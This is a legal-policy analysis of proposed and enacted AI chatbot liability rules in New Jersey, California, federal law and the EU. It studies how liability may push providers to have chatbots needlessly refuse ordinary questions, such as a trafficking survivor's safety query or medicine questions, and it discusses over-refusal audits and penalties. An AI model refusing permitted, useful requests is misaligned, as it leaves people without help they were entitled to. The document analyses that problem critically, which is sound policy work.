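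The drafting leaves it unclear whether a plaintiff must prove an alternative design in a strict liability claim. The requirement refers to the paragraph on negligence, so a plaintiff might argue that it does not apply, but it also describes the product as "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the paragraph on strict liability. Following safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but would not guarantee protection, while breaking them would automatically make the product defective.

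The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could be liable, for example, if its AI agent damaged a stranger's computer system while carrying out a harmless task. Refusing to answer questions would do little to prevent such harm. The developer would reduce its risk more by restricting what the agent could access or requiring a person to approve its actions.

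### California and Europe

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An injured person can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, according to a California State Assembly committee's summary of existing law. An operator that ends the conversation must still provide the referral.

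Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in harmful conversations. Newsom thought the bill might keep minors from using AI at all, and Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* agrees. No company can guarantee what a chatbot will say in every conversation, so the safest response would have been to exclude everyone under 18.

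European Union countries must bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. They do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect once the claimant shows one is likely.

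The directive may not apply to bad advice, because its introduction states that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper's health column once advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that the newspaper was not defective. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's bad answer is information too. A claimant could reply that a chatbot's software produces the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries it.

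A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still largely governs claims for defamation or purely financial loss.

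| Rule and status | Who can sue | Harm covered | Care or state of mind | Money at stake | Safe harbour or defence | Does refusing remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 (in committee) | Users; attorney general | Any injury to a user; privacy and disclosure violations | Liable for injury despite all reasonable care | Damages; $5,000 per violation for some breaches | None for careful providers | Mostly, for harmful answers |
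| New Jersey A5090 (in committee) | Attorney general | Listed crimes, or help with them | Failure to prevent them | $20,000 per violation | Reasonable efforts; exception for public information | Mostly, but so do reasonable efforts |
| AI LEAD Act (in committee in June 2026) | Individuals, groups; federal and state attorneys general | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm; property damage | Negligence, broken promise or dangerous defect | Damages; civil penalties in federal government cases | No full protection for following safety rules | Mostly, but careful design also reduces it |
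| S.1993 (lapsed) | Depends on the underlying law | Depends on the underlying law | Depends on the underlying law | Depends on the underlying law | Would remove Section 230 defence | Depends on the underlying law |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Injured people | Injury from a violation | Failure to follow specific duties | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Following the duties | No, a user at risk must still get a referral |
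| EU Product Liability Directive (national laws due 9 December 2026) | Injured individuals | Injury, psychological harm, property, personal data | Defect, with no proof of fault | Compensation | Defects nobody could have discovered (countries may drop this defence) | Mostly, if answers are covered at all |

### A survivor's question under three rules

Suppose a man has been selling a 24-year-old woman for sex since she was 17. She asks a chatbot how to leave without him finding out and how to deal with old advertisements that show her.

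A useful answer would warn her that he may be reading her phone and suggest planning her departure with a trafficking hotline from a safer device. It would advise her to note the dates and web addresses of the advertisements before asking sites to remove them, because they could help her clear a conviction or claim compensation. It would also tell her not to copy sexual images taken before she turned 18, which may be illegal to keep, and explain how to have them removed. (For intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives her a right to removal.)

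Even this answer carries some risk. The man might find the conversation and attack her, or the person typing might be a trafficker who wants to know how women escape or which evidence to destroy.

Under A5607, the provider would worry most about the attack. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 survivors ask this question, and 300 are badly hurt when they leave if the chatbot refuses to answer, compared with 200 if it answers well. Five of those 200 persuade a court that the answer caused their injuries, and each recovers $1 million. Answering costs the provider $5 million, or $50 per answer, while refusing costs it nothing and leaves 100 more people hurt. A woman hurt after a refusal could try to sue, but she would have trouble proving that an answer would have protected her.

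If courts instead required proof of a defect, she would have to identify something wrong with the answer, and a provider that had given the warning about her phone would have a strong defense. A5607 also requires providers to let users download their chat logs at any time. The logs could help her if she needs evidence, but a man who knows her password could download them too.

Under A5090, her question would pose little liability risk to the provider. Leaving a trafficker is not a crime, and advice on safe departure is widely available. If the question came from a trafficker, the provider could rely on its reasonable efforts to detect him. Trafficking and prostitution are not on the bill's list of crimes, though his conduct might include crimes that are, such as assault or extortion. A provider could still refuse the whole subject to make its efforts look more thorough, but the bill does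 not require that.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the provider would have to consider what a better-designed chatbot would have done. If the model told her to contact the websites immediately and never mentioned that her phone might be monitored, she could argue that a simple warning would have prevented the attack. The Act therefore rewards a careful answer over a careless one, and also over a refusal if the court values the information she needed. But she could also sue for financial or reputational harm, such as if she lost a job because of bad advice on clearing her record. The provider might therefore give her the hotline number and refuse to answer the legal part of her question.

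A New York bill, SB 7263, could increase that pressure by letting people sue over professional advice from chatbots. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that it is unclear what would count as practising a profession. Explaining that some states let survivors clear prostitution convictions is general information, but telling this woman she qualifies looks more like a lawyer's work.

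The ranking changes if the trafficker uses the chatbot against her, perhaps to write threats. She could not use A5607's injury provision, which protects only users. Under A5090 the state could fine the provider, but she would receive nothing. The AI LEAD Act would let her sue if his misuse was foreseeable and the system was defective. A5090 gives the provider the least reason to refuse her question, but it also helps her least if the chatbot harms her.

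### The arguments over strict liability

Supporters of the model bill compare a dangerous chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* says the bill does not outlaw chatbots and is meant to encourage safer technology. EPIC told New Jersey legislators that chatbots were almost entirely unregulated and had contributed to suicides, sexual exploitation, fraud and severe mental illness. Anti-trafficking groups and survivor networks, including the Survivor Leader Network of San Diego, also endorsed the model bill.

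Strict liability would address a weakness of negligence law. A parent whose child has died cannot easily find out how a company trained its model, what its tests revealed or which safeguards it rejected. *Walters* also suggests that courts may accept a warning and general efforts to reduce errors as reasonable care. Strict liability would make the company pay for injuries regardless of fault, which would give it a reason to look for improvements that no judge would think to require. The family would also not have to bear the loss alone.

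Carson argues more narrowly against immunity, because it stops courts from developing rules as they learn about the harm, and he blames Section 230 for leaving families without compensation. His argument supports letting people sue AI companies, but it does not show that a company should be liable when it was not careless and its product had no defect. He also proposes liability insurance and protection for companies that pass independent review.

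NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed an Illinois bill with nearly the same liability wording as A5607. The Illinois House had sent that bill back to its Rules Committee in March. NetChoice argued that the same output can help one person and harm another, that nobody can predict every failure, and that existing negligence and fraud law already covers real wrongdoing. It predicted that companies would avoid developing useful products, and asked whether a provider would be liable when a user ignored a warning.

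The question about ignored warnings is fair, because the bill does not explain what it means for a chatbot to cause an injury. The argument about unpredictability is weaker, because product law applies to medicines even though they also help some patients and harm others. If the developer cannot predict a failure, the user can't either, and the company is better able to insure against it. NetChoice's prediction that products would disappear needs independent evidence, because its members would save money if the bill failed.

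EPIC supports strict liability, but it also provides some of the best evidence of the danger of overblocking. In testimony on a Maryland bill, EPIC (2026) warned that restrictions on content "concerning" sexually explicit conduct would cover sex education and advice on safe sex, and that rules on outputs that "relate to" self-harm would cover messages discouraging it. EPIC wanted the bill to prohibit outputs that encourage self-harm or induce a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

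Yet EPIC's proposed amendments kept liability for any injury a chatbot caused, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. A company worried about this liability might avoid the same conversations EPIC wanted to protect. One sentence in EPIC's draft reduces that risk by letting people sue for defects in design, manufacture or marketing. Requiring proof of a defect for liability would reduce the risk further.

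### Where the FOSTA comparison holds and where it fails

AI liability bills most resemble FOSTA when they single out a subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 New York legislators passed A10379, which places strict limits on chatbots that discuss mental health with minors, and sent it to the governor. A company can comply with such a rule by having its model refuse the subject, much as Reddit banned its escort forum. A teenager who asked how to help a depressed friend would then get no answer.

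Product rules can instead target how a chatbot works. The June 2026 version of the model bill by Winters and colleagues would require providers to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, emotional dependence or compulsive use for minors. A company might stop a companion character from begging a child to stay online, or limit its memory of earlier conversations, while still letting the child ask about suicide or sex. Craigslist couldn't reduce its risk under FOSTA with similar design changes, because the risk came from the subject of the advertisements.

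But a rule about products does not always work this way. When the alleged injury comes from a single answer, the easiest design change is to make the model refuse similar questions. A5607 covers injuries of every kind, so a company could not avoid liability by dropping one subject. It could still drop the subjects that most often come up before an injury, such as overdoses, self-harm and escape from violence, even though a good answer on these subjects can save a life.

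The bills share other features with FOSTA. None penalises a provider for needlessly refusing an ordinary question, and several rely on unclear terms. Like FOSTA, the AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as the National Law Review notes. Large companies are again trying to shape the wording. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought exemptions for some of their main products.

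The AI bills would probably change legal risk less than FOSTA did in 2018. FOSTA removed a defence that websites had relied on for two decades, whereas AI companies may never have had that defence and already face product liability suits. The AI bills also threaten companies with damages and civil penalties, not prison. Conversation is a chatbot company's main product, while Craigslist's personals were a free section of a much larger business. OpenAI and Google are therefore unlikely to withdraw their chatbots altogether, but they could still block a subject that few customers ask about.

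A state law could still affect people in other states. Ross Barnes, a consultant who supports treating chatbots as products, told Giella that companies would build to the strictest state's standard "rather than run fifty versions". That is an advantage if New Jersey's rule leads to a safer design, but if it leads a company to refuse questions about leaving a trafficker, survivors in other states may get the same refusal.

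## Legal designs that aim to prevent overblocking

An AI provider has a reason to refuse a question when the liability it expects from answering is greater than what it earns. Lawmakers can change this incentive by reducing liability for useful answers or by making needless refusals expensive. Most proposals take the first approach, and they were mostly designed for websites.

### Narrow definitions of the harm

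A lawful answer is less likely to lead to a claim if the liability rule defines the harms it covers narrowly. The law professor Danielle Citron, who advised Senate staff on FOSTA, narrowed her proposals because of what happened after the law passed. In 2017, she and Benjamin Wittes proposed a rule that covered every unlawful use of a website. Citron's *How to Fix Section 230* (2023) limits the rule to intimate images shared without consent, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. It defines harassment as persistent conduct, aimed at a specific person, that causes serious emotional distress or fear of physical harm. The rule would not cover a single rude post or sex education.

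Citron would also remove Section 230 protection from sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or keep such material online. Her example is the Candid Forum, whose front page invited "up-skirt" photographs. She prefers this to a Justice Department proposal that would have excluded any site that purposefully facilitated a federal crime, because federal criminal law covers so much that platforms would struggle to apply it. But her own wording covers material that a site has "reason to believe" is abusive, so a cautious site might delete a disputed post after any complaint.

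The evidence for narrow definitions comes mainly from FOSTA, whose vague wording worried both Pounced.org and Reddit. The Dutch takedown test showed that clear wording alone is not enough to prevent overblocking.

This design suits AI if the law defines the answers it covers by what they do, not by their subject. A trafficking law could cover answers that help someone recruit or control a victim, and exempt advice on health, leaving safely, screening clients and clearing a criminal record. The exemption would not prevent overblocking if a provider could rely on it only after a long trial. A trafficker could also disguise a request as a safety question, so the law would have to protect a provider if the conversation gave no sign of this.

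### Actual knowledge

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host can be liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. The Ninth Circuit also requires actual knowledge in survivors' claims under FOSTA. A knowledge requirement removes the need to delete doubtful posts in advance, but false complaints can undermine it, and it can reward hosts for staying ignorant. The DSA weakens that incentive, because a host does not lose protection merely for investigating its own content in good faith.

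Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so a strict knowledge standard could leave the company with almost no liability. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might then avoid checking what their models produce. They would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI, since a model has no intent, and instead ask whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce false statements. They also argue that good-faith efforts to remove falsehoods should not increase a developer's liability.

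Making liability depend on what the company knows is more useful for repeated errors. If a chatbot keeps accusing an innocent mayor of a crime, the company can learn of the specific falsehood from a complaint and correct it. Because the model writes each answer afresh, there is no stored text to take down, so a law that required the company to "remove" the accusation would encourage it to block the mayor's name, as OpenAI apparently did with Brian Hood. A duty to correct the false claim would do less damage.

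### Reasonable care with a safe harbour

Citron and Wittes wanted Section 230 to protect only websites that took "reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses" of their services, but they did not list the steps. Citron later decided that leaving the steps undefined would make companies guess what a jury would accept and could revive the moderator's dilemma.

Her 2023 version lists six duties. A platform would need a way to report abuse, a process for handling reports, and measures to stop the abuse recurring. It would also have to keep records that help victims identify their abusers, remove intimate images posted without consent, and remove material that a court had found unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission or another agency could update the list.

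Someone impersonated Matthew Herrick on the dating app Grindr and posted nude images of him, and Grindr did not stop it despite more than 100 emails. A court dismissed his suit against Grindr because of Section 230. Under Citron's rule, Grindr would have had to prove that it took the required steps, and a jury would have decided whether it did.

Citron accepts that companies would settle some weak claims and remove some lawful posts, but she considers this worth the risk because harassment also silences people. She cites a survey of 1,296 American adults by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in which 87% said they would speak or write online as much as before, or more, under a new law with tough penalties for cyber harassment. Women were more likely than men to say they would share more. The survey is a fair reply to anyone who counts only deleted posts, but the respondents were predicting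 their own behaviour. They were also responding to a law against harassers, which gives platforms less reason to delete posts than one that made platforms liable.

For AI, Henderson and colleagues propose a safe harbour for developers that follow best practices. For example, a search engine would not use a purely generative model to report what is on the internet, and developers would use human feedback in training. They also suggest limits on what models can say about sensitive subjects. These limits could fail to prevent overblocking, because a company might qualify for the safe harbour by refusing to discuss those subjects.

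They identify a similar danger in defamation law. Developers can measure whether a statement is positive much more easily than whether it is true, so they might train models to say only nice things about people. Such a model would defame nobody, but it would conceal true information about a sexual predator.

A safe harbour for documented testing should require companies to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a company that refused all questions about medicines to avoid dangerous answers would fail. The case for this version of the safe harbour is mostly theoretical, apart from the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

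### Liability for design

Under a product-design rule, liability depends on whether a feature was unreasonably dangerous, so one bad answer does not prove a violation. The developer can reduce its liability by changing the feature, without making its model stop answering questions. The lawsuits against Character.AI used this approach, and the AI LEAD Act would extend it.

The evidence is mixed, since Character.AI eventually excluded minors from open-ended chat. Plaintiffs can also argue that refusal was the safer design. To prevent this, a statute could treat refusal as a reasonable alternative design only if it would have prevented more harm than it caused across all users who ask similar questions.

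Lawmakers should also avoid favouring one technology over another, such as quotation over generated text. Text quoted from an existing source can still mislead people. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search about what to do when someone has a seizure, where Google extracted a list of things *not* to do and presented it as the answer. Courts would do better to consider how often each design misleads people.

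### Duties across the whole system

The DSA also regulates how platforms make decisions. Platforms must give users reasons for removing content, hear appeals and cooperate with certified outside dispute bodies. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to free expression. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of worldwide turnover, but as under Germany's hate speech law, leaving up one doubtful post is unlikely to bring a fine. Regulators can also treat excessive removal itself as a failure.

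*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People mainly contest decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is not the error rate for all removals.

In early 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms and the rest removed content reported as illegal, according to European Commission figures that Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe. Appeals limited to legally required removals would therefore have covered almost none of the mistakes. Liability could still have influenced decisions made under platforms' own terms, because companies can write broad terms to reduce their legal risk, as Reddit did.

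The outside dispute settlement bodies have had less success. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues compare reports from five of them. User Rights, a German body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. But in 66% of its decisions on restricted content that it expected to see, the information was missing, and it ruled for nearly all of those users without a full review. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 7,000 default decisions because it could not see the content. Users won 59% of the 3,000 cases it could review. That 59% is better evidence of platforms' mistakes, although people who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most.

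Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes over removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially harmful posts left online. The Centre says platforms are unable or unwilling to supply what it needs to review the vast majority of suspension cases.

The decisions are not binding, and platforms differ widely in how often they follow them. According to Eder and colleagues, the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. (Two of the writers work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.) The EU makes platforms pay for the process but lets them ignore the result, which Fiala and Husovec's experiment did not allow. This removes much of the incentive to avoid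 overblocking.

Judging the whole system suits AI better than judging single answers, because a provider makes millions of similar decisions with the same software. The DSA's appeal rules fit AI less well because they concern platforms that publish users' posts, and so generally don't cover a refusal by a stand-alone chatbot. An appeal may also take up to 90 days, which is too long for someone who needs to know tonight whether two medicines are safe together.

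### Penalties for false complaints

A penalty for false complaints protects lawful material without reducing liability for real harm. The penalty in US copyright law is weak because it covers only provable losses. The DSA requires platforms to warn people who often send plainly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a time. Suspension is cheaper than a lawsuit, but a complainant can return under another name.

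The right penalty for a false complaint depends on how often false complaints are discovered. If a businessman would gain $5,000 by having a true report of fraud suppressed, and one false complaint in 20 is discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to deter him. A penalty that large could also frighten a survivor who cannot prove she never consented to a photograph. It should therefore apply only to deliberate lies, so it will not cover careless complaints sent in bulk.

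Henderson and colleagues cite research by Eugene Volokh showing that some people have invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove material about them. A penalty for such false claims could protect true statements by AI models from people who demand that a company block their names. But it would not help with most refusals, because a model or filter usually refuses without anyone having complained.

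### Limits on damages and legal costs

A cap on damages limits what a company can lose from one answer. In the earlier medicine example, the provider earned 2 cents per answer, and one answer in a million led to a claim. It would answer only if a claim cost it less than $20,000, including fees. The victim's injury cost $200,000, so a cap low enough to change the provider's decision would leave her with at least $180,000 in uncompensated losses. Caps are therefore a poor remedy for overblocking by free products. Removing fixed awards that exceed the real harm is easier to justify because it doesn't reduce compensation for actual harm.

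Dismissing weak cases faster would harm genuine victims less. Suppose that for every valid claim in the medicine example, nine people bring claims that fail, and each failed claim costs the company $100,000 to defend. Expected liability per answer rises from 30 cents to $1.20. If a judge could end the weak cases after $20,000 of legal work, expected liability would be 48 cents, and a specialist medical service that earned 50 cents per answer would stay open.

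The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* combines a duty of care with changes to court procedure. Citron suggests that judges might decide early, after limited fact-finding, whether a platform qualifies for protection from liability, but she is unsure whether this would satisfy the constitutional right to a jury. An early ruling can also be wrong if only the company has the evidence of its carelessness. In a case about an AI model, the judge would at least need to see the safety tests and the relevant conversation.

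The evidence that the size of the legal risk matters comes from military hospitals and copyright complaints, and neither shows how AI providers would respond to a liability cap.

### Putting a price on wrongful refusal

Companies now lose little from a needless refusal except the user's goodwill. A charge for each needless refusal could change that without forcing them to answer dangerous questions. In the medicine example, refusing avoided 30 cents of expected liability and gave up 2 cents of income, so a charge of more than 28 cents would lead the provider to answer. A charge of 98 cents, the amount the user lost, would make the provider account for the full value of the answer. The provider would still refuse the requests that a good classifier had flagged, because each carried $29.70 in expected liability.

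Because no regulator could value every refusal separately, the practical alternatives rely on samples. The simplest is to make companies publish their over-refusal rates. Customers could then compare products, and a company that refused too often would lose more business. Leading developers already publish some figures, but they choose what to count and can leave out their filters, as Anthropic did.

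A useful rule would require tests of the finished product, including its filters, with separate results for free and paid versions and for each subject. Without results by subject, a provider could refuse half of all harmless questions about sex work and still report a low overall rate of wrongful refusals, because few people ask them. Someone other than the provider should regularly write new test prompts, since models can learn to pass an old test without becoming more helpful.

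Publishing error rates can still encourage the wrong behaviour if a company reports only one kind of error. An audit that scores both kinds avoids this, but the auditor must decide how much weight to give each. As an invented example, suppose people send 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones.

| | Needless refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses 5% of harmless and 95% of harmful requests | 5,000 | 50 |
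| Model B refuses 25% of harmless and 99% of harmful requests | 25,000 | 10 |

Model B prevents 40 more harmful answers but makes 20,000 more needless refusals, or 500 for each harmful answer prevented. If a needless refusal costs the user $1, Model B is better only if the average harmful answer does more than $500 of damage. Harmful answers about biological weapons might do that much damage while those about contraception might not, so one standard for every subject would be a mistake.

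If a company fails such an audit, an agency could fine it or withdraw its safe harbour. Withdrawing the safe harbour is easier to administer because nobody has to put a price on each refusal. Tests such as RefusalBench show that auditors can measure both errors, but they don't show that a legal duty would change how companies train their models. Auditors would need to measure carefully, because a gap like the one between Jordan's two counting methods could decide whether a company lost its protection.

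Users could also have a right to an explanation or a review, since a refused answer has no outside author who could appeal. If the company briefly told users which rule applied and whether a filter or the model stopped the request, honest users could rephrase it more easily. Dishonest users would benefit too, so a company might reasonably give less detail about refusals on weapons than on medicines. The model's own explanation of why it refused may be wrong.

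Human review of every refusal would cost far more than most answers are worth. A provider could instead have a second model recheck refusals immediately and pay people to review a sample. Individual appeals make more sense when a provider suspends an account, flags a user as high risk or denies a biologist access to a less restricted model. Those decisions last, affect many requests and leave a record that an outside body can examine.

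### The free-speech objection

A law that compels a company to answer raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Citron relies on this case to oppose laws in Florida and Texas that restricted social media companies' power to remove posts. She also argues that few people would use a site that had to carry harassment and spam. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, and the majority treated selecting posts for a feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same would be true if a company left the decision to an AI model.

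It is unclear whether a chatbot's refusal is protected speech, and the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to decide at an early stage whether a chatbot's output is protected. But a statute that ordered a company to explain abortion, or to write in favour of a cause it opposed, would be easy to challenge on free-speech grounds. A rule that lets the company refuse but withholds an extra legal protection if it does is less coercive, although a court could treat the loss of a valuable protection as a punishment.

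Disclosure rules are safer but can still be challenged. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other disputed categories. An error rate is more factual than a definition of hate speech, but calculating one requires someone to decide which requests are harmless, and the company may disagree on a subject such as abortion. State rules could face another obstacle if courts hold that the good-faith protection in Section 230(c)(2) also covers a model's refusal to write something.

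### Expiry dates and required studies

Congress could make a liability law lapse after, for example, four years unless it votes to renew the law. Companies would still face liability in the meantime, so an expiry date would do little to reduce their incentive to overblock, and services that closed might not reopen afterwards. The benefit is that supporters would have to defend the law with evidence. By contrast, if a protection from liability has an expiry date, companies may cut back their services before it ends. Brown's *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet* criticises a proposal to let Section 230 itself expire.

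FOSTA had no expiry date, and Congress has shown little interest in its effects. Brookings counted more than 25 bills to amend or repeal Section 230 in the 2019–20 Congress and over 20 in the next one by early 2022, with practically no discussion of FOSTA. Goldman's *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA* highlights a research review by Lindsay Gezinski and Kwynn Gonzalez-Pons that called for a full analysis of the law's costs and benefits, including whether it reduced trafficking or merely moved it.

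The SAFE SEX Workers Study Act would have required much of this research. Its sponsors first introduced it on 17 December 2019 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Introduces SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, 2019). Brown (2024), in *The SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, explains that Representative Ro Khanna had wanted to repeal FOSTA but doubted that a repeal bill would pass, and hoped that data would persuade his colleagues. The House bill attracted 19 co-sponsors the first time and 13 when it was reintroduced in 2022, but neither version advanced.

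Khanna and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried again in December 2024 with a bill requiring two studies, each due within a year. The health department would have studied sex workers' health, housing, safety and dealings with the police, partly by interviewing community organisations. The Justice Department would have studied trafficking investigations, victims' ability to sue and access to online services, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*. The sponsors also asked the departments to do the research voluntarily. Congress Docket's *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act* (2024) shows that the Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and advanced no further. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and there is no sign that anyone has reintroduced it.

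The study would have started more than six years late, with no official record of conditions before the law. Its sponsors also weakened their case for a neutral inquiry by announcing a conclusion in advance. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Lawmakers Introduce Bill, Send Letter Urging Study* (2024) states that GAO had confirmed that FOSTA only made trafficking cases harder to pursue, but GAO had not separated the law's effects from those of the Backpage seizure.

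An AI liability law could avoid these problems by funding measurement before it takes effect. An independent team would send the same harmless requests to the main models every month, starting a year beforehand and continuing afterwards. The team would include requests on subjects the law does not cover, so that a general change in the models would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. It would also count injuries and payments to victims, since refusals alone would not show whether the law reduced harm or helped victims get compensation.

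### Box-ticking and unpaid victims

The strongest objection to safe harbours is that companies will get certified while people continue to get hurt. A developer could pass an approved test, then change its model and still be protected when someone later dies, so the victim's family would receive no compensation. *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that a safe harbour would be problematic alone but could work if the law also required good faith. A company that knew its tests missed a serious danger would then lose protection.

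That helps only victims of companies that act in bad faith. A better compromise is a safe harbour that blocks punitive damages and fixed penalties but not compensation for proven physical injury. The company would still have some reason to refuse to answer, because compensation alone came to 20 cents per answer in the medicine example. Lawmakers therefore cannot both fully protect careful providers and make them compensate every victim.

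Insurance, which Carson has proposed for AI, makes a company's costs more predictable and ensures that a small developer can pay a claim. But an insurer may require the developer to avoid the topics of suicide, drugs or abuse altogether, or charge more if it does not, and these terms would again lead to overblocking.

A compensation fund can pay for injuries without charging a provider more for answering risky questions. The United States created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, and now finances it with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. People must claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. If one in a hundred of a chatbot's answers were medical, a levy of 0.2 cents on every answer would cover the 20 cents of expected injury costs from each medical answer. The provider would still earn money by answering,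 and the injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

The fund would have to decide whether an answer caused an injury, which is harder than linking a vaccine to a known side effect. A flat levy would also give companies little reason to improve. Regulators could charge companies more if audits find many harmful answers or many needless refusals, so a company could not lower its levy by refusing more.

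### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below concerns evidence about overblocking, so a promising design that nobody has tried comes near the bottom.

| Design | Best evidence | Strength | Fit with AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appeals at the provider's expense | A laboratory experiment found fewer wrongful takedowns; EU bodies reverse many decisions, but Meta seldom complies | Moderate | Good for account bans, poor for single answers |
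| Narrow definitions with exceptions | Companies and volunteers blamed FOSTA's wording for closures; clear copyright rules did not stop Dutch hosts | Moderate | Good |
| Actual knowledge | Avoids advance removal in theory; takedown tests show that it weakens after a complaint | Moderate, with mixed results | Good only for repeated errors |
| System-wide duties | Platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions on appeal; no comparison with platforms outside the DSA | Limited | Good |
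| Limits on damages and legal costs | Indirect evidence from hospitals and copyright | Limited | Good for weak claims; caps can leave victims unpaid |
| Published refusal rates and two-error audits | Researchers can measure both errors; no test of a legal duty | Limited | Very good |
| Reasonable care with a safe harbour | Economic theory and one trial-court ruling | Weak | Good if tests cover needless refusals |
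| Liability for design | A few company responses, including a ban on all minors | Weak | Good for features, poor for single answers |
| Penalties for false complaints | Abuse is well documented, but the effect of penalties is not | Weak | Limited to complaints about named people |
| Insurance or a compensation fund | Experience with vaccines | Weak for AI | Good if the levy does not depend on the subject |
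| Expiry dates and required studies | FOSTA shows the cost of having neither | Untested | Good if measurement starts before the law |
| Direct charges for wrongful refusal | Theory only | Untested | Possible through samples, with free-speech risks |
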